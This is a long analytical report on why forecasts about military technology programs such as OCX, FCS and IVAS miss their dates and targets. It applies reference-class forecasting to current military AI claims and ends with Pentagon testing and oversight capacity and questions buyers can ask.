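The two dates that were met were both for a first version and less than a year away when officials announced them. The three missed dates were roughly six to ten years away. A near deadline leaves less time for plans to change, and the people setting it often know that much of the work is already done, as Anduril did with NGC2. Five dates are too few to measure this effect, and the cost column has even fewer entries.

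Altius is the only clear case in which a vendor alone made the claim. Military or civilian officials made or shared all the other claims, so the cases do not fit well with the idea that salesmen misled innocent buyers.

The last column lists only people who were right, so readers cannot use it to rank sources. It leaves out, for example, the Defense Science Board panel that endorsed Strategic Computing.

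### Hope and calculation

Some forecasters sincerely believe dates that are too early. Kahneman and Tversky, whom Voth and colleagues quote, called scientists "notoriously prone to underestimate the time to complete a project", even when they have long experience of delays. The best evidence of this in the table comes from OCX, where the Pentagon's review teams had no contract to win, yet every date they gave was too early.

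Voth and colleagues found the same tendency in 116 programs that began between 1962 and 2012. About three in four were late in reaching a first usable capability, and the average overrun was 37.6 percent, with no clear trend over that period. If the forecasts had been unbiased, only about half the programs would have been late. These figures cannot be used to determine how much of the bias was honest rather than deliberate.

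Deliberate understatement should be worst when a program needs approval and fade once its funding is secure. FCS fits this pattern, since the Army left four systems out of its 2003 plan to save money and restored them after development began. Costs also tend to grow more in programs approved when money was scarce, which is consistent with the pattern. GAO adds that the Pentagon often awards very large development contracts quickly in the name of preserving the industrial base, which gives officials a reason not to question a low estimate.

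Understatement explains Patriot less well, because the Army had bought the missiles before the wartime claims began. Intent is also hard to prove. Clint Kelly admitted adding 20 percent to the vision researchers' numbers for DARPA's land vehicle, but he considered the final schedule too easy, so he was probably an honest optimist.

### The winner's curse

A winning bid can be far too low even if every bidder is honest and unbiased. Suppose five companies independently estimate a job that will cost $1 billion. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percent, and each company bids its estimate. The buyer takes the lowest bid, which probably comes from a company that underestimated the cost.

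The textbook section *The Winner's Curse and Linkage* shows how to calculate the size of the effect, using the reverse case of buyers bidding for an item. If the errors are normally distributed, the lowest of five estimates averages 1.163 standard deviations below the true value. With a standard deviation of 20 percent, that is 23.3 percent below, so the winning bid averages about $767 million. The job then costs $233 million more than the bid, an overrun of 30 percent.

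More competition makes the winner's curse worse. The lowest bid is about 11 percent too low with two bidders and 31 percent with ten. The curse is weaker if the companies share some errors, for example because they all misread the same requirement. If shared errors account for half the variance, the lowest of five bids is about 16 percent too low on average, not counting the shared error.

The curse also makes vendors look more biased than they are. A buyer learns the true cost only of jobs that someone won, so it never sees the high estimates that would balance the low ones. Experienced bidders can protect themselves by adding a margin, about 30 percent in the five-bidder example. They have less reason to do so if the government will reimburse their costs.

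OCX is the best case in the table for testing the winner's curse, because Raytheon beat Northrop Grumman with a bid that proved much too low. With two bidders and a 20 percent spread in their cost estimates, a winning bid of $886 million would imply a true cost of about $1.0 billion. The contract had reached nearly $2 billion by December 2014, so the curse can explain only a small part of the growth. It may matter more when the Pentagon chooses among programs, because the Pentagon is likely to fund those whose sponsors most overestimate what they can deliver for the money.

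### Demonstrations, integration, requirements and enemies

Vendor-run demonstrations help explain why people believed some of the claims, but not why the products fell short. Martin Marietta's rehearsed drives made DARPA's vehicle look more capable than it was, and NGC2's first live fire did not reveal that the system lacked access controls. OCX had no comparable demonstration, yet its sponsors were too optimistic for years.

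Late integration fits the ratings in the function column better. The Army planned to finish the FCS design before the first major test of the network. OCX and DCGS-A did much better in the factory or laboratory than in realistic conditions. MSS, the only system rated "met" for function, was connected to real units and weapons every few months. Its developers also had an easier job, because they could choose which connections to make first and had promised less.

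Changing a program's requirements is expensive when developers have to redo finished work, but it does not always hurt the program. Raytheon said that most of the OCX requirements changed early in the work, though it had an interest in saying so. The purpose of MSS also changed, from intelligence toward artillery, and the software improved. The outcomes probably differed because the officer in charge of the MSS exercises had left the requirements open, whereas Raytheon had already agreed on a price and a schedule for OCX.

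Enemy adaptation explains few of the shortfalls in the table. Russian jamming clearly hurt Altius, and roadside bombs weakened the case for lightly armored FCS vehicles. Iraq's Scuds confused Patriot by breaking up, but the breakup was accidental. Most of the other claims fell short before an enemy could interfere. That is a reason for caution about NGC2, which has so far faced opponents only in exercises.

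### What operators can and cannot judge

Operators quickly find out whether they can use a tool, as analysts did with DCGS-A, but they are much worse at judging its effect on the enemy, as Patriot crews were. MSS users can tell that the software saves them time but may never learn whether a target was correctly identified.

Complaints about usability can mislead too, especially early ones. A soldier in the first exercises with MSS said the technology didn't work, but thousands of people later relied on it. A complaint is more worrying when users repeat it after the developers have had time to respond.

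### A check on the pattern: the IVAS headset

The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is not one of the seven cases, so it offers a partial test of these explanations. When the headset moved into production in March 2021, Microsoft (2021) wrote that it would "keep Soldiers safer and make them more effective". Under the plan in Microsoft's *U.S. Army to use HoloLens technology in high-tech headsets for soldiers*, soldiers would see through smoke with thermal sensors, and around corners by viewing the picture from their rifle's sight. The company would make more than 120,000 headsets, and the first soldiers would get theirs that September. "Inevitably, IVAS is going to save lives," said Master Sergeant Marc Krugh, an adviser to the program.

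The developers of IVAS had collected almost 80,000 hours of soldiers' feedback by February 2021, and it exposed faults that checking against a specification would have missed. For example, the dial Microsoft had designed for the computer that soldiers wear on their chests broke off when they crawled. Alex Kipman, who created the HoloLens headset on which IVAS was based, said that with this dial "we would have passed the spec".

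The complaints also came early. According to Janes, the Pentagon testers' report for 2021 listed headaches, nausea and neck strain. By then the Pentagon had authorized the Army to buy up to 10,000 headsets, provided it fixed problems found in an earlier test.

The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (April 2022) found that the Army surveyed soldiers after each test but had never defined the minimum level of acceptance it needed from them. Poor survey results could therefore lead to a new design, but no result would automatically stop the purchase. The inspector general warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system soldiers might not want to use. The Army replied that its regulations already covered the matter.

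In the decisive test two months later, an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headsets and one with its existing equipment, and did better with the existing equipment, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. On a live-fire range for pairs of soldiers, those wearing IVAS hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, and some had trouble telling friend from foe. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's Army Goggles Left US Soldiers With Nausea, Headaches in Test* (2022) reports that more than 80 percent of those with discomfort felt it in under three hours, though soldiers also reported better navigation and coordination.

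This test included a comparison and a direct count of hits, both of which Patriot's crews lacked in 1991. The soldiers' opinions agreed with their shooting results. That supports the view that operators judge usability well, but showing the effect on their aim required testing on a range.

Microsoft's private forecast was much more accurate than its advertising. Neowin's *Leaked memo reveals Microsoft isn't too cheery about its HoloLens deal* quotes an internal memo written before a test in early 2022, which said, "We expect soldier sentiment to continue to be negative". The forecast was right about soldier sentiment but slightly too pessimistic about reliability, since the headset met its requirement for time between system failures at that event, before doing worse in June. The memo shows that a vendor may know about a problem well before its customers read about it, but it does not show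 that Microsoft disbelieved its promises when it made them a year earlier.

No later version went through an equivalent test. The vendor itself tested the changes for version 1.1 in 2023, and DOT&E staff watched part of the work. DOT&E reports that the program office ran its own trials of version 1.2 in fiscal 2024, and that in April 2025 the Army canceled that version's operational assessment and approved the transfer of Microsoft's contract to Anduril.

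GAO put the program's cost at $1.8 billion in June 2026. The nearly 10,000 headsets going into storage are from the first two versions. Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026) quotes a July GAO report that calls them "obsolete". Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them* reports the Army's reply that more than 400 prototypes of version 1.2 had improved reliability and low-light vision enough, but were "unaffordable to produce at scale".

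By the standards used for the seven cases, IVAS missed its targets for function, quantity and date. Even counting the stored headsets, the Army received about 8 percent of the 121,500 it had planned to buy. DOT&E, the inspector general and the soldiers all gave useful warnings.

Engineers on both IVAS and MSS worked closely with soldiers and revised the product in short cycles, so close contact with users is not enough to ensure success. The programs probably differed partly because developers can rewrite software between exercises but cannot so easily make lenses and batteries lighter. Carmen Malone, an assistant inspector general who audits defense purchases, blamed immature technologies and unstable requirements, according to Task & Purpose. MSS users could also switch off a poor model and keep the map, whereas a soldier cannot easily ignore a bad display in front of his eyes.

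### When testers and auditors mislead

A test measures one version on one occasion. The 2022 results are still the best evidence on IVAS, but they may understate how well version 1.2 performs. A product can change even during a test. DOT&E's latest annual report describes an infrared pod for the Navy's F/A-18 fighter that at first averaged 4 hours between failures. After two software updates it averaged 12 hours, still far below the required 40.

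The requirement may be out of date. The Navy planned the Zumwalt destroyer mainly to attack targets on land, then changed its primary mission to striking ships and other targets at sea. GAO reports that the program is revising its test plan to match the ship's changed capabilities. A poor score against the old mission would be little help to a commander who wants to use the ship for the new one.

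The Army's personnel and pay system, IPPS-A, is a counterexample to another complaint about testers, that they give little credit for later repairs. After a limited test exposed problems, the Army tested the fixes in fiscal 2025. DOT&E reported that users no longer needed most of their workarounds and that developers had corrected the security faults, though users still rated the system only "marginal" for usability. Testers can give credit for repairs if the service pays for another test, but that credit appears only in the later report.

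Sometimes a test produces too little data to judge a system, and this can be mistaken for a bad result. In a 2024 trial of an Army air defense launcher, the simulation failed to model the missile's flight in most engagements, so DOT&E had to base its assessment of effectiveness on two live flight tests. DOT&E could report that the launcher had defeated some of the intended threats, but not how it would perform against the rest.

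Auditors have a different weakness, since they often judge how a program is run rather than what it produces. GAO's 2026 assessment gives the Navy's hypersonic missile program its lowest mark for several practices, including building a complete digital model of the system. The program says it has completed multiple successful flight tests from launch to target. GAO may be right that better practices would make future versions faster to develop, but its marks are not a forecast of whether the missile will work.

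The table summarizes what each kind of source contributed across the cases, including IVAS.

| Source | What it knows best | What it tends to miss | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the product works and which faults remain | Conditions it has not tested, and rules it has not understood | The IVAS memo; Ghost drones; security rules for OCX |
| Program office | The requirement, the budget and the contract | Trouble that has not yet reached a milestone, and doubts about its own plan | FCS; OCX |
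| Operators | Whether they can use a tool under pressure | Its effect on the enemy, and errors it does not display | DCGS-A; Patriot; MSS |
| Operational testers | How one version performed under known conditions | Later repairs, rare faults and anything the test left out | DCGS-A in the laboratory; IVAS |
| Cost estimators and auditors | How similar programs turned out | Whether troops will find the product useful | FCS; OCX |
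| Outside analysts | Incentives and recurring bureaucratic problems | Technical details, and how soon a technology may improve | Replicator; Strategic Computing |

### Famous failures

The seven cases are a poor guide to how often military technology fails. Failed programs leave behind audits, hearings and sometimes lawsuits, which make them easier to study than programs that deliver working equipment on time and attract little attention. Secrecy also distorts the record, because some successes and failures never become public.

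Suppose 30 of 100 programs fail, and half of the failures become famous but only a tenth of the successes do. Then 15 of the 22 famous programs will be failures. A critic who always predicts failure would be right for 30 percent of all programs but 68 percent of the famous ones. The last column of the first table therefore probably overstates how accurate the pessimists were.

Lists of bad programs also group together programs that failed in different ways. GAO's June 2026 report includes the F-35 fighter among its examples of waste because the original development program ended more than a decade late and cost $250 billion more than planned. But the aircraft is in service with many air forces, so it would rate much higher on function than FCS or OCX.

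Famous cases make failure look too common, and Voth and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by including every program with the necessary records. Their 29 programs for command, communications, computing and intelligence are the closest match to the software cases. The median planned time to a first capability was 68 months, and the median actual time was 86. Raytheon took about 185 months to get OCX accepted, so that program was very unusual. However, their sample, like that of Jones and colleagues, leaves out canceled programs, which makes failure look too rare.

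## Using the record to judge current AI claims

The record of past programs can give a starting probability for a new claim, but only if the past claims were of the same kind. Claims about military AI come in three kinds. A capability claim is about what a model can do, such as find tanks in satellite images. A trial claim is about what a complete system did in an exercise, such as when soldiers fired howitzers using the Army's NGC2 prototype. A fielding claim is about what ordinary units will have by a certain date, such as Replicator's promise of thousands of autonomous systems within two years.

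Anyone with access to a model can check a capability claim fairly quickly by running it on new data. A trial claim is harder to check, because an outsider needs to know who chose the conditions and how many attempts failed. Nobody can check a fielding claim before the promised delivery date, so the buyer has to rely on a forecast. Evidence for one kind of claim is often weak evidence for another. A high test score makes a successful trial somewhat more likely, but it has little bearing on how many drones a factory can build.

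### How to make the forecast

*The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches* (Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic, 2010) describes how builders use reference class forecasting to set budgets. An estimator works out how far comparable past projects exceeded their estimates, decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, and adds the matching percentage to the new estimate. For example, if 80 percent of past projects overran by less than 40 percent, adding 40 percent to the estimate leaves about a 20 percent chance of exceeding the resulting budget.

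For a claim that will prove either true or false, the steps are:

1. State the claim so that it can fail, with a number, a date and a definition of success.
2. Choose comparable cases by what people knew when they made the promise, not by how the cases ended.
3. Count how often such promises came true, and allow for the size of the sample.
4. Adjust for evidence about the new case that the class does not already reflect.
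5. Give a range, then repeat the calculation with a different class.

The choice of reference class can matter more than the arithmetic. Liu and colleagues list several studies of road projects, with average overruns of 8 percent in a sample of 610 projects, 20 percent in a sample of 167 and 86 percent in a sample of eight.

Other methods are sometimes more accurate than reference-class forecasting. Liu and colleagues compared cost estimates for road projects, based mainly on reference classes, with estimates for Australian water projects, in which experts had priced the risks of each component separately. The water estimates were more accurate, and 10 of 11 actual costs fell within the predicted range. But the sample is small, and water projects may be easier to predict.

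### Five thousand drones in 24 months

Suppose a vendor says that 5,000 of its autonomous drones will be in service with American forces in 24 months. The standard used for the seven cases requires at least 85 percent, or 4,250 drones, for success. Drones should count as in service only if ordinary units can use them in operations, which excludes any in a warehouse or on order.

A reasonable class is military programs that promised a quantity of advanced equipment on a schedule. Six well-documented examples are available.

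| Program | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-2 missiles, 1990–91 | Emergency production for the Gulf | More than planned |
| Future Combat Systems | Equipment for 15 brigades, the first by 2010 | None |
| IVAS headsets | More than 120,000 headsets, the first in 2021 | About 8 percent |
| Orca uncrewed submarines | Five prototypes | One by September 2025, the others late |
| Replicator | Multiple thousands of systems in 24 months | Apparently hundreds |
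| Drone Dominance, first order | 22,320 drones in four and a half months | 60 percent after more than five months |

Only one of the six succeeded, a base rate of 17 percent. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from under 1 percent to 64 percent. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives two out of eight, or 25 percent. The class probably contains too many famous failures, but the rate is similar in Voth and colleagues' sample of 116 programs, which leaves out canceled ones. About a quarter of those programs reached a first usable capability on time.

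This vendor has a funded order and a factory already building 200 of these drones a month, enough for 4,800 in 24 months. But no ordinary unit has tested the software that lets one operator direct many of them. Adjusting the forecast for these two facts is easiest in odds. A probability of 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3. If the working factory triples the odds, they become even, and if the lack of testing then halves them, they become 1 to 2, which makes the forecast about 33 percent.

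The tripling and halving of the odds are matters of judgment. The factory and the order count as one piece of evidence because they usually go together, and counting them separately would exaggerate their weight. Starting from 10 percent instead of 25 would give a forecast of 14 percent, and starting from 40 would give 50. A fair forecast is therefore about one in three, and probably between 15 and 50 percent. If the vendor had only a prototype and no order, a forecaster might cut the odds to a third instead of tripling them, giving a forecast of about 5 percent.

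The estimate changes little if the base rate comes only from the uncrewed or largely robotic programs, which are Future Combat Systems, Orca and Replicator. None of the three succeeded, so the corrected base rate is 20 percent and the same adjustments lead to 27 percent. The estimate would be much higher if the drones turn out to be simple ones that a pilot steers by video. The 11 Drone Dominance suppliers delivered an average of about 1,200 such drones each in a little over five months. At that pace a supplier would need about 22 months to deliver 5,000, which suggests roughly an even chance of success. The working factory would raise that to 75 percent, and the doubt about the coordination software would no longer apply.

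The buyer should therefore find out how autonomous the drones really are before arguing about the multipliers. A planner who has to choose a date can also use past delays. In most decades, the median program ran about 27 percent over its planned time. At that rate, a program planned for 24 months would take about 30.

### When AI beats the forecasts

This class would be a poor guide to capability claims. General-purpose AI models have often improved faster than outside experts expected. In 2022 a forecasting tournament collected predictions from 169 people, including experts in AI or other fields and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent probability to the results that AI achieved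 on four mathematics and language tests, and domain experts had given 24.6 percent. The four results are not independent, since many of the same advances contributed to them, but each was better than most forecasters had expected.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. His forecasts and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. A group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most and did so again in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

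Forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, most with a few years' experience in AI. The table compares their median forecasts with the tournament's. The last two rows, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), concern the longest software task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need.

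| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance | Achieved in July 2025 |
| Same | Domain experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance | Same |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs, end of 2025 | Survey median | 88% | 80.9% |
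| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks, end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Longest software task, end of 2026 | Experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Same | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 3.5 hours | Same |

Whether developers did better than skeptics depends on the question. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Published scores for employees of the leading AI companies as a group are hard to find.

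The closest substitutes are forecasts by people who once worked at those companies or share their expectations. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that progress on measurable items reached about 65 percent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, but AI sped up the companies' own research less than predicted. The group graded itself, but it had little reason to invent a shortfall. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 forecasters in the 2025 survey, though the list includes only staff who agreed to share their names.

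Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published bold forecasts in 2024, including AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. A June 2026 scorecard, *Situational Awareness*, finds revenue well behind that figure. Skeptics tended to underestimate how quickly models would improve, and the boldest enthusiasts often expected results too early. The typical informed forecast was the most accurate on benchmarks but still missed revenue by almost half.

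By August 2026, some enthusiasts had become too cautious. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra grades ten predictions she made in January, using two AI models to help with the grading. She judges that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her forecast, but no AI system had organized a 100-guest wedding on its own, which she had given a 20 percent chance of happening that year. Organizing a wedding requires dealing with venues, caterers and guests, so it is closer to fielding a military system than solving a mathematics problem is.

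Forecasters in the 2022 tournament showed a similar contrast in other fields. They underestimated how well AI would do on tests but were too optimistic about climate technology. Domain experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Carbon capture requires financing and building plants, much as drone programs require building drones.

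Military fielding dates depend on governments as well as companies, and government decisions are also hard to time. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018 and scores 57 percent when partial successes earn half credit. Its editors found that they had been better at predicting what AI companies would do than what governments and dealmakers would do.

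### What faster models can speed up

AI can spread quickly in office work, where little else has to change. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial AI models, to its staff. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said users rose from 80,000 that month to 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. The companies had already built the models, and staff could use them on their existing computers.

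Michael also said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). Such savings are plausible because current models are good at drafting from existing papers, but he did not say whether the five hours include checking the draft. A count of users also includes people who tried the site once.

Weapons and command software have more stages, and AI may speed up only some of them. Raytheon took about 114 months to finish writing the GPS control software after winning the OCX contract, then another 71 months to qualify and test it before the Space Force accepted it. If AI had made the first stage ten times as fast, the total would have fallen from 185 months to about 82, still longer than the 66 months promised in 2010. AI could also have helped with the second stage by finding and repairing defects. But it could not have decided which computers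 the government would trust, and the problems that ended the program appeared only when testers connected OCX to the rest of GPS.

Security approval can be quick if leaders want it. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on May 1, 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. But permission to run a model on a network does not show that the model can reliably do a particular military task.

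Fast progress can add work. Kane and Chaudhry point out that generative models change constantly, unlike older military AI that did one task and stayed fixed. A new version may make different mistakes, so somebody has to test it again and users have to learn when to distrust it. If a thorough test takes two months, the newest tested model will always be at least two months old. Better models also don't fix a shortage of motors or batteries, which delayed the Drone Dominance suppliers.

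### Who can check the claims now

The Pentagon has fewer people to check these claims than when it tested DCGS-A or IVAS. The 2025 cuts left DOT&E with about half its authorized civilian posts. In its March 2026 report, issued under acting director Carroll Quade, DOT&E calls for significant investment in test ranges and facilities for AI and other new technologies, and describes plans to speed up its work.

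DOT&E intends to use data from contractors' tests and to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. It also wants to build diagnostics into software so that faults show up early. This could help a great deal, since a tester who saw data from the start might have caught more of the OCX defects early. The risk is that contractors choose the conditions of their own tests. The plan will work only if DOT&E can obtain data from failed runs as well as successful ones, and still has enough staff to study it.

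A separate office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), is in charge of the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" program, which is supposed to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of that February. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarizes GAO's other findings. At that time the CDAO had filled three of its ten authorized Responsible AI positions. The council that coordinates the work across the military did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. CDAO officials blamed other priorities. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to define how the council works and to fix the staff shortage.

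GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) notes that the projects included target recognition and a system to defeat camouflage. Ten projects are too few to give a rate for all 378, and a system can work well without matching a list of principles. But a system that nobody monitors could lose accuracy without anyone noticing, as Maven's models did in some exercises until soldiers switched them off.

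In August 2025 the Pentagon also moved the CDAO down the hierarchy, placing it under the research and engineering chief instead of the deputy secretary. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change lets the office "move much more quickly". It may speed up delivery, but the same chain of command now promotes AI and oversees its safety.

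Even a well-staffed office needs the right data, and Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, question whether the Pentagon can get enough information from companies that treat their systems as trade secrets. A contract can settle this in advance by giving the government rights to the data and the right to run its own tests. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* found that the Pentagon and other agencies were not collecting lessons on these subjects from earlier AI purchases, so each new buyer may have to learn them again.

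### Does faster buying justify lighter testing?

Officials have a serious argument for buying weapons faster. Toh and Ayoub report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called the purchase of new weapons "unacceptably slow", and that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, blames regulation and bureaucracy for weakening deterrence against China. Sankar's company would gain from faster purchases, but the argument does not depend on him. Troops may suffer while they wait for a useful tool, and the version being tested may be replaced before a long test ends. In Ukraine, a drone's software can become obsolete within weeks.

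The Pentagon acted on this view in its January 2026 AI strategy. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules that are not in statute, and it required the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers deserved to go, but they argue that rushed evaluation can slow adoption, because troops who do not know how a model fails will come to distrust it and stop using it. They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has said nothing about their status. There is not yet any public evidence that the strategy has produced faster results.

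Whether a test is worth the delay depends on what it is likely to catch. Suppose a test would delay a tool by two months and has a 25 percent chance of catching a serious fault that would otherwise make units lose a year of use. Skipping the test then saves two months, but the expected loss is three. If the chance is only 10 percent, the expected loss falls to 1.2 months and skipping the test makes sense.

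This calculation supports light testing for a program that drafts routine reports, since a person can easily correct a bad draft. It supports much heavier testing for software that recommends targets, because a wrong strike does far more harm than lost time and nobody can reverse it. The calculation also depends on how common serious faults are. Officials who want to skip tests have to assume that such faults are rare, but they were not rare in the cases where testers published results, such as DCGS-A and IVAS.

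Speed and testing also conflict less than the debate suggests. The 18th Airborne Corps gave soldiers new versions of the Maven Smart System every 90 days and learned from each exercise. A buyer can field a tool to a few units, record every failure and expand only if the failure rate falls. This is faster than a single large test at the end, but it requires people to collect the data, and the Pentagon has too few of them.

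### Questions to ask

The most useful question about a capability claim is how often the model fails on unfamiliar data. The most useful question about a trial claim is who chose the conditions, and about a fielding claim, how much work remains after the demonstration. The table lists these and several other questions, with the kinds of answer that should raise or lower a buyer's confidence.

| Question | Stronger answer | Weaker answer |
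|---|---|---|
| What will ordinary units have, and when? | A number of working systems by a fixed date | "Thousands on contract", or a change in culture |
| How often does it fail? | Successes, misses and false alarms from every attempt | A total of targets hit or hours flown |
| Who chose the conditions and measured the result? | Testers with no stake in the product | The vendor or the program office |
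| Did they test the version on sale? | Yes, and they repeat the test after major updates | They tested a prototype or an older model |
| Is it better than what troops use now? | The same troops tried both | Nobody compared them, or the units differed |
| What work remains? | The factory already builds enough, and troops are training | The vendor still has to find parts or obtain security approval |
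| What happens when the enemy adapts? | Engineers near the front send updates within weeks | The next contract will cover it |
| How did this source's earlier forecasts turn out? | A dated list that includes the misses | A selection of successes |

The table leaves out whether the vendor will accept a fixed price. In Christensen's study, fixed-price contractors were about as overoptimistic as the others, even though the risk of losing money gave them a reason to forecast more carefully. A vendor that accepts a fixed price may show only that it believes its own claim.
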